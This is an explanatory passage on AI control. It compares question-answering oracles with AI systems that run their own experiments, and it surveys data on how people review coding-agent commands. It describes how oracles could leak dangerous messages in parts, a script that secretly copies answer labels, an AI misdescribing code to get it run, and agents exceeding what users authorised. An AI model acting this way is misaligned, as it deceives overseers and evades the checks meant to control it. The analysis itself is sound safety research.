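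*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a system in which the erasure happens only during planning. The system learns a model of the real world, then builds a deliberately false version in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts events in the false version and displays that answer in the real world, so people can read every answer. But learning becomes difficult, because the system has to predict how people react to a blank screen and its records may contain no such cases. Holtman suggests either hiding some real answers at random or learning from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, which told them as little as a blank screen would.

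### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets users read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The users write a list of permitted answers, none of which should be able to bring about an escape. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the users could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

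One example question is which company on a list L will have the best-performing shares over the next week. If the chosen company finishes in place r, the reward is (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies on the list. With 101 companies, choosing the winner earns 1, choosing the one in 26th place earns 0.75 and choosing the last earns 0.

An oracle's answers can make themselves true because people read them. For example, a trusted oracle's stock tip might push up the price of the shares it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it.

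The design can also help users choose which research project is most likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. In the running example, the projects might be 1,000 training scripts that people have already checked. The researcher would run the oracle's pick and a random script, then compare how much of the performance gap each recovers.

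The reward must cover only one answer at a time, because an oracle that cares about later rewards might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They might ask each oracle for half of the answer. If they can only check the halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

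### When the AI runs the experiment itself

Both counterfactual designs work because an answer does nothing until somebody reads it. In the first three of the five arrangements, the AI's proposal is still text when it leaves the system, and a random device could delete it before anybody used it. An AAR, however, has already acted by the time it reports. If it fine-tunes the student and a device then erases its report, nobody learns the score, but the run has still used the processors, saved a new model and possibly overwritten files.

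Holtman's version has the same limit. His method also covers agents that do more than display text. Such an agent plans in the invented world but carries out its chosen action in the real one. Planning this way can remove a reason for choosing a harmful command, but it does not lessen the effects of a command that turns out to be harmful.

The counterfactual oracle's design can't simply be applied to an AAR's experiments. An AAR's reward is the performance of a student that exists only because the AAR's commands trained it. If the designers keep those commands from affecting the world, they will have no student to measure.

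A sandbox is a partial substitute. The AAR's commands can change what is inside it, but the builders try to block any effect outside and wipe the sandbox after each run. Wiping can't recall a message that has already left, so every outside connection a sandbox had in the trial by Wen and colleagues was a possible route to lasting effects. Holtman describes a related problem, in which a stop mechanism that halts one agent does not automatically halt a second agent that the first has already started. He calls the general problem unsolved.

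A run is useful only if people keep something from it, such as the score or the method. Whatever they keep works like an oracle's answer. Even if they wipe the sandbox perfectly, the run can still affect the world when they use the method on a larger model.

Experiments are a problem for counterfactual oracles too. Suppose a researcher asks one to write the script that recovers the largest share of the gap. To score a hidden answer, the automated system would have to run the script, so the oracle's code would run in exactly the cases that earn it a reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee requires a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate, which is much harder to ensure when the system runs submitted code than when it compares two numbers. Asking what score an existing script will get would be safer, since the answer is only a number.

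### Ten bits and two thousand

Bandwidth measures how much choice a system has. A choice among N options carries up to log₂ N bits, so a yes or no carries up to one bit and a choice among 1,000 answers up to about 10. If an AAR issues 200 commands in a run, choosing each from a list of 1,000, its choices carry up to about 2,000 bits in total.

The ratio of 200 to 1 understates the gap. A safety team could read all 1,000 of the oracle's possible answers before asking it a question. The AAR could produce 1,000²⁰⁰ different sequences of commands, a number with 601 digits, which is too many for anyone to check in advance. Bandwidth measures how much room a system has to choose an output that nobody has examined.

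The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how much harm it can do. If a system can choose only between keeping and deleting the sole copy of a model, its choice carries one bit, while 2,000 bits could encode a cooking recipe. The damage a choice can do depends on what it is connected to, and on whether the people who wrote the list of options judged each one correctly.

Bandwidth doesn't separate oracles from AARs either. An oracle that writes a 200-word answer, choosing each word from 1,000, has about 2,000 bits of choice, as much as the whole run of commands. The low-bandwidth oracle is safer because it chooses from a short list of answers, and most systems that only answer questions have no such list. The bit count also leaves out feedback. An AAR sees the result of one command before it chooses the next, whereas the oracle writes all 200 words before anybody reacts.

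Limiting an AAR to a short list of permitted commands would be less safe than limiting an oracle to a short list of answers. One command might download a file, another make it executable, and a third run it. A reviewer could reasonably approve each command without approving the combination. The two 5-bit messages posed the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check and reward each part before asking for the next, but this is hard in research, where the value of an early step may become clear only at the end of the run. Rewarding an AAR for its final score also makes one reward cover many commands, which the low-bandwidth design rules out.

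### A causal definition of an agent

Bit counts and causal arrows describe what a system can affect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for whether a system acts because of those effects. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for deciding what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects.

The simplest example is a mouse between two squares, with cheese in the right-hand one 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75 per cent of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. It would also switch if the ice usually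 carried it the wrong way. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Thermostats are harder to classify. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat keeps working as before, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the trained policy is fixed but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

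Applying the test to an oracle means changing how readers react to its answers, letting the training process adjust, and seeing whether the answers change. An oracle scored on labels that no reader can affect would keep giving the same answers. So would a counterfactual oracle, as long as the change affected only people who had read its answer. But if readers ignored the newspaper and the chance of a run stayed at 10 per cent, the bank forecaster's best forecast would drop from 100 per cent to 10. By this test, it was trying to influence the bank, and it is the only one of the three that is an agent with respect to its readers. All three would adapt if their developers changed the scoring rule, so each, together with its training, is an agent with respect to its score.

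A diagram can hide this difference. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward recommendation software for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, to stop it from pushing users towards extreme views. On the diagram, the software has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the developers built the model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model and, through it, the software's policy. An oracle trained on a model of which answers people rate highly could have the same problem, even if no live reader affects its reward.

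An AAR easily passes the test with respect to its experiments. If the teacher's most confident labels were usually wrong, training on them first would hurt the student, and the AAR would see the lower score and try something else without being retrained. Someone could object that its policy was always to try methods and keep the ones that work, and that only its commands changed. On that reading, an AAR with fixed parameters is in the same position as the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes and how finely they are divided. If the modeller treats the whole run as one decision and the final method as its outcome, the run adapts. The definition is useful for asking what a system is trying to influence, but its dependence on the modeller's choices makes it a weak basis for a difference in kind.

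An AAR that is an agent with respect to a benchmark score is not necessarily one with respect to its supervisors. That needs a separate test, such as changing how supervisors respond to reports and seeing whether the reports change. But an AAR that needs permission for each command might learn to choose commands that its supervisor tends to approve. Similarly, in another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a person can override an agent's decisions, and the agent generally gets more reward by taking the overrides into account.

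In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts the reward for each possible action and an "actor" takes the action with the best prediction. Because the critic is rewarded for accuracy, a modeller who doesn't count the actor as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues say this is wrong, because the two parts together are trying to do so. An oracle that predicts the score of each training script could play the critic, and a researcher who always ran the top-ranked script would be the actor. If she reads the scripts and sometimes refuses to run one, the critic's predictions alone no longer determine which script runs.

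## The argument that running the experiment is a break

A researcher who reads an oracle's scripts can refuse to run one. An AAR starts its scripts itself, so nobody has to agree to each run. The strongest case that this is a break in kind makes four separate claims about such a system:

1. It changes its environment without a human decision.
2. Each step it takes depends on the result of the last.
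3. People review its work only after the work has had its effects.
4. It takes too many steps, too fast, for anyone to follow.

Each of the four claims can be true without the others, but it is easy to assert them together because all four are true of a busy coding agent. A payroll program pays thousands of people faster than anyone could follow, though no payment depends on how the last one turned out. When a chess program analyses a position, each step depends on the last, but the program changes nothing outside its own memory.

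### Control and access

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang 2026) gives a formal model that helps to separate the claims. The model covers programs that send questions to an AI and pay for every token, the word fragments that language models read and write. Wang uses "oracle" for any black box that a program can question. An ordinary oracle in this model is "stationary", meaning that the same question always has the same odds of getting each possible answer.

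Wang calls an oracle agentic if it has goal-directed control, environment access or both. With goal-directed control, the system breaks a goal into parts, asks itself questions, checks partial results, revises its plan and decides when to stop. With environment access, it can read or change things such as files, databases and web pages. Wang notes that deployed systems often have both capabilities.

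The model describes the environment with a few parts:

- a set of states, where a state records the current condition of everything relevant, such as files, permissions and running jobs;
- a set of actions, which are commands such as deleting a file, applying a patch or running a build;
- a transition rule f, which takes a state e and an action u and gives the next state, f(e, u);
- an observation rule g, which gives the part of a state that the system can see, such as a directory listing or a test report.

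In the running example, the starting state e₀ might contain the two models and the teacher's labels. The action u₁ runs the script that trains the student on the confident half. The next state, e₁ = f(e₀, u₁), contains the same files plus a newly trained student, and g(e₁) might be a log with the student's score. Later steps follow the same rule, eᵢ = f(eᵢ₋₁, uᵢ). A command that cannot run leaves the state unchanged. The formal model assumes that the same command in the same state always has the same result. Wang thinks this assumption fits a code sandbox but not a live web service, so the formal model suits arrangement 4 better than arrangement 5.

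An AI needs write access as well as read access to change its environment. Making each step depend on the last requires control, but no environment. A chat model that drafts an answer, finds a mistake and rewrites it before replying already works this way, but it is still an oracle because it outputs only an answer. So step-by-step dependence alone can't be the break.

The transition rule also doesn't depend on who issued the command. If an AAR and a researcher type the same command in the same state, the same thing happens. Any difference between them has to come from how they choose commands and who can stop them.

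### Testing the claims

| Arrangement | Changes its environment without a human decision | Each step depends on the last result | Review comes after the effect | Too many steps, too fast to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI gives advice and a person writes the code | No | Only if the person reports results back | No | No |
| 2. The AI writes code, which a person reads and runs | No | Only if the person reports results back | No | No, if the person reads all of it |
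| 3. A person runs the AI's code unread | Unclear: a person decides to run it without knowing what it does | Inside a script that reacts to its own results, or if results go back to the AI | Yes, if anyone reviews it at all | Sometimes, since one script can contain thousands of operations |
| 4. The AI runs its code in a sandbox | Yes, inside the sandbox | Yes | Yes, for changes inside the sandbox | Often |
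| 5. The AI runs its code with access to outside systems | Yes, outside systems included | Yes | Yes, unless someone must approve each command | Often |

Acting without a human decision comes closest to a difference in kind. Every AAR does this for most of its commands, and no oracle does. But the property also has to matter for safety, and the size of the danger depends more on what the code can reach than on whether a person decided to run it. A script that someone runs on a work computer without reading it can do more damage than an AAR in a good sandbox.

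Drawing the line at late review instead puts unread code on the same side as the AAR and only the first two arrangements on the other. The division then depends on whether anyone has read the code, and an oracle can write code of either kind.

Wang's model gives a way of measuring what late review costs. Take any state and ask whether some sequence of commands could still reach the goal. "Goal loss" happens when an action moves the environment from a state where the answer is yes to one where it is no. In the running example, deleting the only copy of the student model would count. When an ordinary oracle gives a wrong answer, the usual cost is another question, but a wrong command can end the project, and a reviewer who finds it afterwards can only report it. If each step t has a probability πₜ of causing goal loss, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through H steps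 without one is

(1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_H)

If each command carries a one in a thousand risk of goal loss, the chance of avoiding it is 82 per cent over 200 commands and 14 per cent over 2,000. Wang shows that if every route to the goal passes through m points that each carry at least a fixed risk, that risk caps the chance of success however many tokens the system uses.

The same arithmetic applies to a person who runs 2,000 unread commands. The arithmetic also leaves out most of what a safety team would worry about, because goal loss covers only damage to the system's own task. For example, an AAR that overwrote a colleague's model and then finished its experiment would have caused no goal loss.

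The differences in speed and number are a matter of degree. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* adds a reason why an agent is hard to follow even at modest speeds. The calling program receives only the final response, and two calls with similar questions and answers can involve very different amounts of work. Wang observes that users of commercial agents such as OpenAI Codex or Claude Code may not learn how the system used its tokens even after it has finished. Detailed logs would help if someone had time to read them. Nobody could have kept up with Anthropic's nine agents, but a person could follow an AAR that ran two experiments a day.

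### Pasting the results back

Someone who doubts there is a break can point out that an oracle's user can do everything an AAR does. A researcher asks the oracle for a training script, runs it, pastes the score into the chat and asks what to try next. After 50 rounds, the oracle has steered the same series of experiments an AAR would have run, only more slowly.

Wang's results partly support this. If people have a full description of how an agentic oracle works, including the questions it puts to an ordinary oracle, they can build a program that uses only the ordinary oracle. This program produces the same sequences of environment states with the same probabilities and uses no more tokens. Wang adds that such a description is often unavailable for commercial systems, which rely on private tools and memory.

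Without the description, the ordinary oracle may still manage the task, but it keeps no record of earlier calls, so the user has to resend the history each time. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens of new results, an agent that keeps its own history reads 100,000 tokens. The ordinary oracle reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 10 million. If reusing history costs the agent a tenth of the price of new text, its total cost rises to the equivalent of about 1.1 million tokens, and the gap shrinks to roughly nine to one. These figures come from a task that Wang designed so that the right action at each step depends on every detail of the history. In ordinary research, a short summary would often be enough.

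The person is equivalent to Wang's simulating program only if she carries out every command exactly as given. Unlike the program, she can become suspicious halfway through, so the usual reply to the objection is that delay gives her a chance to stop. In the 50-round version she has 50 chances, each after seeing the previous result. If the share of the gap recovered jumps from 0.3 to 0.99 overnight, she might wonder whether the script has found the correct labels, even if she has never read it.

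Keeping a person between the steps slows the loop more when each step is short. Suppose a researcher takes five minutes to look at a score and start the next run. If each run lasts two hours, the loop is only about 4 per cent slower, at least while she is at her desk. If instead the AI issues commands that take two seconds each and she considers each one for 30 seconds, the loop takes 16 times as long. For slow experiments, then, removing her saves little time except on nights and weekends. For ordinary coding commands, the delay is long enough that people will want to stop reviewing each one.

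Delay alone gives less protection than it seems to. It lets the researcher stop the second step after seeing what the first one did, which doesn't help if the first step did the damage. A single script can also contain a thousand operations, and then she has only one chance to refuse, before any of them run. Yudkowsky granted that a person's approval adds something but didn't manage to say what. One partial answer is how many times the person could stop the process, weighted by how much she knows each time. Both can vary gradually, and a person who pastes results back by hand can have many chances to stop the process while knowing little at each one.

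### What it means for a human to decide

The idea that a person's decision cuts the link between an adviser and what happens next is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is in *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act, and say it breaks the chain of causation.

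In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this passage in the case of a man who had supplied a drug to someone who injected it and died. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, the judges treated informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions, and held that a supplier does not cause such decisions.

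In the running example, the rule would give advocates of a break the distinction they need. When a researcher reads a script and runs it, her act comes between the AI's answer and the trained student, but no second person acts when an AAR runs the script.

The rule is meant to settle a different question from the one a safety team asks, though. In *Causation in the Law*, a 2005 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that shares the book's title, Honoré says people use the idea of a cause to predict what will happen, to explain what did happen, and to settle who is responsible. The breaks concern responsibility, and he says explicitly that they are not physical gaps in the course of events. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended the same rule, denied that it was "a scientific theory about the universe". A script that deletes a colleague's models does so whether or not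 a court would blame the person who ran it. The law also holds only people and bodies such as companies and states responsible, so a broken chain would make a difference to the AI's developer but not to the AI.

Honoré gave a reason for the rule. Without some limit of this kind, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible, and people would lose the sense that their achievements are their own. That is a good reason to care about who decided, and it may help explain why a human decision feels so important in arguments about AI, but it has little to do with how likely an accident is. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for choice and abnormality, the two principles at the centre of Hart and Honoré's theory, so the rule seems to match how people ordinarily judge causes.

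### Whether running unread code is an informed act

If the rule is nevertheless the right way to mark the break, it matters whether a researcher who runs a script without reading it has made a free, deliberate and informed decision. Nobody forced her and she meant to run it, so her decision was free and deliberate, but it may not have been informed.

Williams thought that the second person must have "full knowledge of what he is doing". She doesn't meet that standard, because she knows that she is running a training script but not what the script does. Someone could answer that she is informed about the risk she chose to take, because she knows that unread code sometimes deletes things. But choosing to drink from an unlabelled bottle is different from choosing to drink from one you know contains poison.

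An English murder case suggests that courts can require a person to know a good deal before his decision counts as informed. Benjamin Field, who had persuaded an older man of his affection and become a beneficiary of the man's will, wanted him dead. One evening he encouraged the man to drink large amounts of whisky, and the man died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal upheld Field's conviction, reasoning that the decision to drink was not informed because the victim did not know that Field meant the drink to kill him. It compared him to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

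*Novus Actus and Beyond* criticises this reasoning, arguing that Field's intention changed nothing about the drink. The earlier ruling should also not count as the last word, because the Court of Appeal gave judgment on a later appeal in April 2026 (*R v. Benjamin Field*). But on either view, a researcher who has not read the script is in a weaker position than Field's victim, because she lacks information about the script itself. If the court's earlier approach is right, even reading the script may not be enough. A researcher who understood every line, but did not know that the AI had chosen the script to get more computing time, would lack the kind of knowledge that Field's victim lacked.

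The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further conditions for a later human act to break the chain in English and American law. Among other things, the later person must act independently of any motive the first person supplied and be seriously at fault for the harm. Serious fault usually means intending the harm, though recklessness is sometimes enough and carelessness never is.

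These conditions are awkward for anyone who wants to base a difference in kind on human decisions. Suppose three researchers each run the script that secretly copies the correct labels. The first reads the script, sees what it does and runs it anyway because she wants a high score. She probably breaks the chain. The second reads it carefully but misses the relevant line, and the third never opens the file. Neither of these two intended the copying, and unless the third was reckless, neither breaks the chain. The legal rule thus treats the careful reader the same as the one who never looks, though the careful reader will catch many bad scripts that the other will run.

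Honoré's account also treats deceit as a special case. People would naturally say that someone who deceives another person into acting caused the act, but not that someone who merely advises or encourages it did. An oracle that described the label-copying script as an ordinary training script would count as a deceiver, and so as having caused the run, even though a person read the description and chose to go ahead.

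The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's approach. He saw nothing mysterious in causing someone else's voluntary act, and proposed that the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* builds on this to explain decisions that the formula handles badly. In one, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. Her refusal was fully deliberate, but the court still held that the attacker had caused her death.

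Feinberg's test applies well to unread code. If a researcher has run every script the AI has ever given her, her decision to run the next one is highly expectable, so it does little to separate the AI's output from its effects. If she turns down one script in three, her decision separates them more. Feinberg also asked how strong a push the person needed. It takes almost nothing to get someone to press a key, so by that measure her act may be more her own. These two considerations support opposite conclusions, and both are matters of degree. So the version of the old idea that best survives the court cases does not sharply separate an AI whose code people run from an AI that runs its own.

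### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives reasons to expect that the person in the middle won't stay there. The economic reason is that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole system. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision of a high-frequency trading system, making the rest infinitely fast would only double the speed of trades. Firms therefore remove people. Gwern connects this with the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital, because having few people in the loop makes it hard to understand a fault and step in before the losses mount.

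People may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including slips of the mouse. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because only the result of the game matters. A script that tests an alignment method could produce a good benchmark score and also delete somebody's files, and a person might be useful mainly for noticing that sort of thing.

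Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can match any tool because it can always choose only to reply, and it can do better wherever an action helps. Gwern adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The essay lists actions that improve a system's performance, including choosing which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how large each training step should be and which experiment to run next.

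Most of these actions happen inside the system's own computation or training and affect nobody outside. They help by letting each step depend on the last, which an oracle can also do. Wang's results support this, since the savings from keeping a history appear even when the system has no access to an environment. Choosing the next experiment is the main exception, and it matters most for alignment research. Gwern notes that a trial designed to stop as soon as the answer is clear can need a fraction of the usual sample. Similarly, an AAR can abandon a poor training method after one bad score, while an oracle that had to propose 50 scripts in advance could not. But an oracle can do the same if its user pastes the scores back, so here the AAR is faster and more convenient, but its user loses the chance to object.

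Parts of the essay weaken the case for a sharp line between the two kinds of AI. Gwern argues that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers that the algorithm can model and control to varying degrees. Gwern's example is Google Maps, which Karnofsky uses as his model of a tool. Its users change the traffic by following its directions, which in Gwern's view makes them "appendages" of the software.

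These arguments make it likely that people will move from reading scripts to running them unread, and then to letting the AI run them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book, makes a similar case more recently, arguing that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents and that companies build agents because customers want them. This trend is good evidence that a rule confining AI to answers would be under constant pressure. It doesn't show whether the rule marks a difference in kind, because people can be under pressure to cross a sharp boundary or to move gradually along a scale. Better performance doesn't show a difference in kind either, since a fast car performs better than a slow one but is still the same kind of thing.

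An oracle might even recommend that it become an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool AI that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its controller's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else available, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. If a researcher asks how to recover as much of the performance gap as possible by Friday, the AI could truthfully answer that she should let it run the experiments. If she agrees, she makes one decision about the AI instead of 50 decisions about scripts.

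## Code that people run without reading it

In arrangement 3, a researcher asks the AI for a training script and runs it without opening the file. She may not notice that she has stopped deciding about each script, whereas a researcher who lets an AI run her experiments knows this. The argument for counting arrangement 3 as a kind of oracle is that the AI only answered a question and a person took the last step. The strength of that argument depends on how often people refuse code that they ought to refuse, and the companies that make coding agents now have some data on this.

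### A dangerous command in a routine session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it used to show a permission prompt, asking the user to approve or refuse a command before it ran. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans. In this mode a classifier, an AI model that decides which commands to allow or block, checks them instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic used to defend the change.

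Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' choices with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

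The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

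The testers blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they blocked 6. So in this experiment, asking a person to check whatever the classifier let through would have added very little protection.

Testers also blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Those who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so part of the fall may reflect who was still being tested at that stage rather than fatigue.

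### Reasons to discount the result

Anthropic had a product change to justify, and it chose both the commands and the comparison. Its article doesn't list the commands or give the number of harmless ones the classifier blocked during the study. That number matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills the gap. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up"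 a proposed change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant by their own requests, and Anthropic accepted that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

The testers were also working in an artificial environment and not on their own projects, so they could reasonably think that nothing was at stake, whereas a researcher has models and data she doesn't want to lose. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger. Developers working on their own code would probably block more than 13.6 per cent of the commands, but it would be surprising if they blocked close to 89 per cent.

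Some evidence from real projects supports this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. Among sessions where the user approved commands by hand, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

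### Prompts, plans and interruptions

In records of ordinary use, Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users approve by reflex, but the number alone is weak evidence because most commands are harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions through Anthropic's public API were irreversible. If one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

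Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules exempt anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as exempting everything, because a Python script can do whatever the user's account can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so the agent could run commands without waiting for the user's approval.

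Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Part of the rise may come from people gradually turning off a default they never liked, which asked them to approve each action. People who reach 750 sessions are also those for whom the tool has worked well.

The same users interrupt more often as they gain experience. New users stop Claude in about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it makes running unread code look less careless than the approval figures suggest. But an interruption usually comes after some commands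 have already run, so it works much better against mistakes that build up slowly, such as an agent pursuing the wrong approach for half an hour, than against a single command that deletes a folder.

Users treat plans differently from commands. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. People clearly read some of what an AI proposes, but it's less clear that they are looking for danger when they do.

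Anthropic hasn't published people's reasons for rejecting plans, but it has published their reasons for interrupting Claude, which is a similar kind of objection. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed what they wanted. Only "doing too much" comes close to a safety concern. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and Anthropic could not check the results by hand because of privacy. If people reject plans for similar reasons, most rejections express a preference about how to do the work.

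A rejection out of preference still shows that someone read the plan and made a choice, so plan approval gives the user real control over what the AI tries to do. She has much less control over how the AI does it. In the running example, a researcher could consider a plan to train on the most confident labels first and agree to it. If the script also copies the correct labels from the scoring server, the plan might not mention it, and then she would find out only by reading the script. She has chosen the method, as she would after an oracle's advice, without agreeing to the copying.

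### Review at a firm that doubled its output

Anthropic makes the tool that all these figures describe. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to the product. The company gave the researchers its records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, but had no part in the analysis.

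The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests, going by the company's own labels. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
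| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, though a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the starting shares held in early 2025, people reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 210 of the later 310. The number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

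These records measure reviewing, and reading is harder to observe. A colleague can study a change carefully and approve it without comment, and when a change has no human reviewer, the engineer who submitted it may still have checked what the AI wrote. Reviewers' attention was spread more thinly because there was much more to review, not because they approved AI's work without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging.

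The drop in reading did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, and developers who submitted AI-written changes did not spend disproportionate time fixing bugs afterwards. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, because the measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The firm is also a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and they expect smaller gains elsewhere.

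The company closed the gap mainly by having AI review AI's code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) calls the extreme version a "lights-off" factory, in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. It also points out that most tests of AI reviewers score them by how well they match human reviewers' comments, which are a poor guide to what is wrong with the code. So firms are relying on AI reviewers before anyone has measured well how many bugs they miss.

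### A million lines in eleven days

The port of Bun shows how much code one person can produce with an AI without reading all of it. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude do the port in 11 days in May 2026. The change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in that time, he would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour without sleeping.

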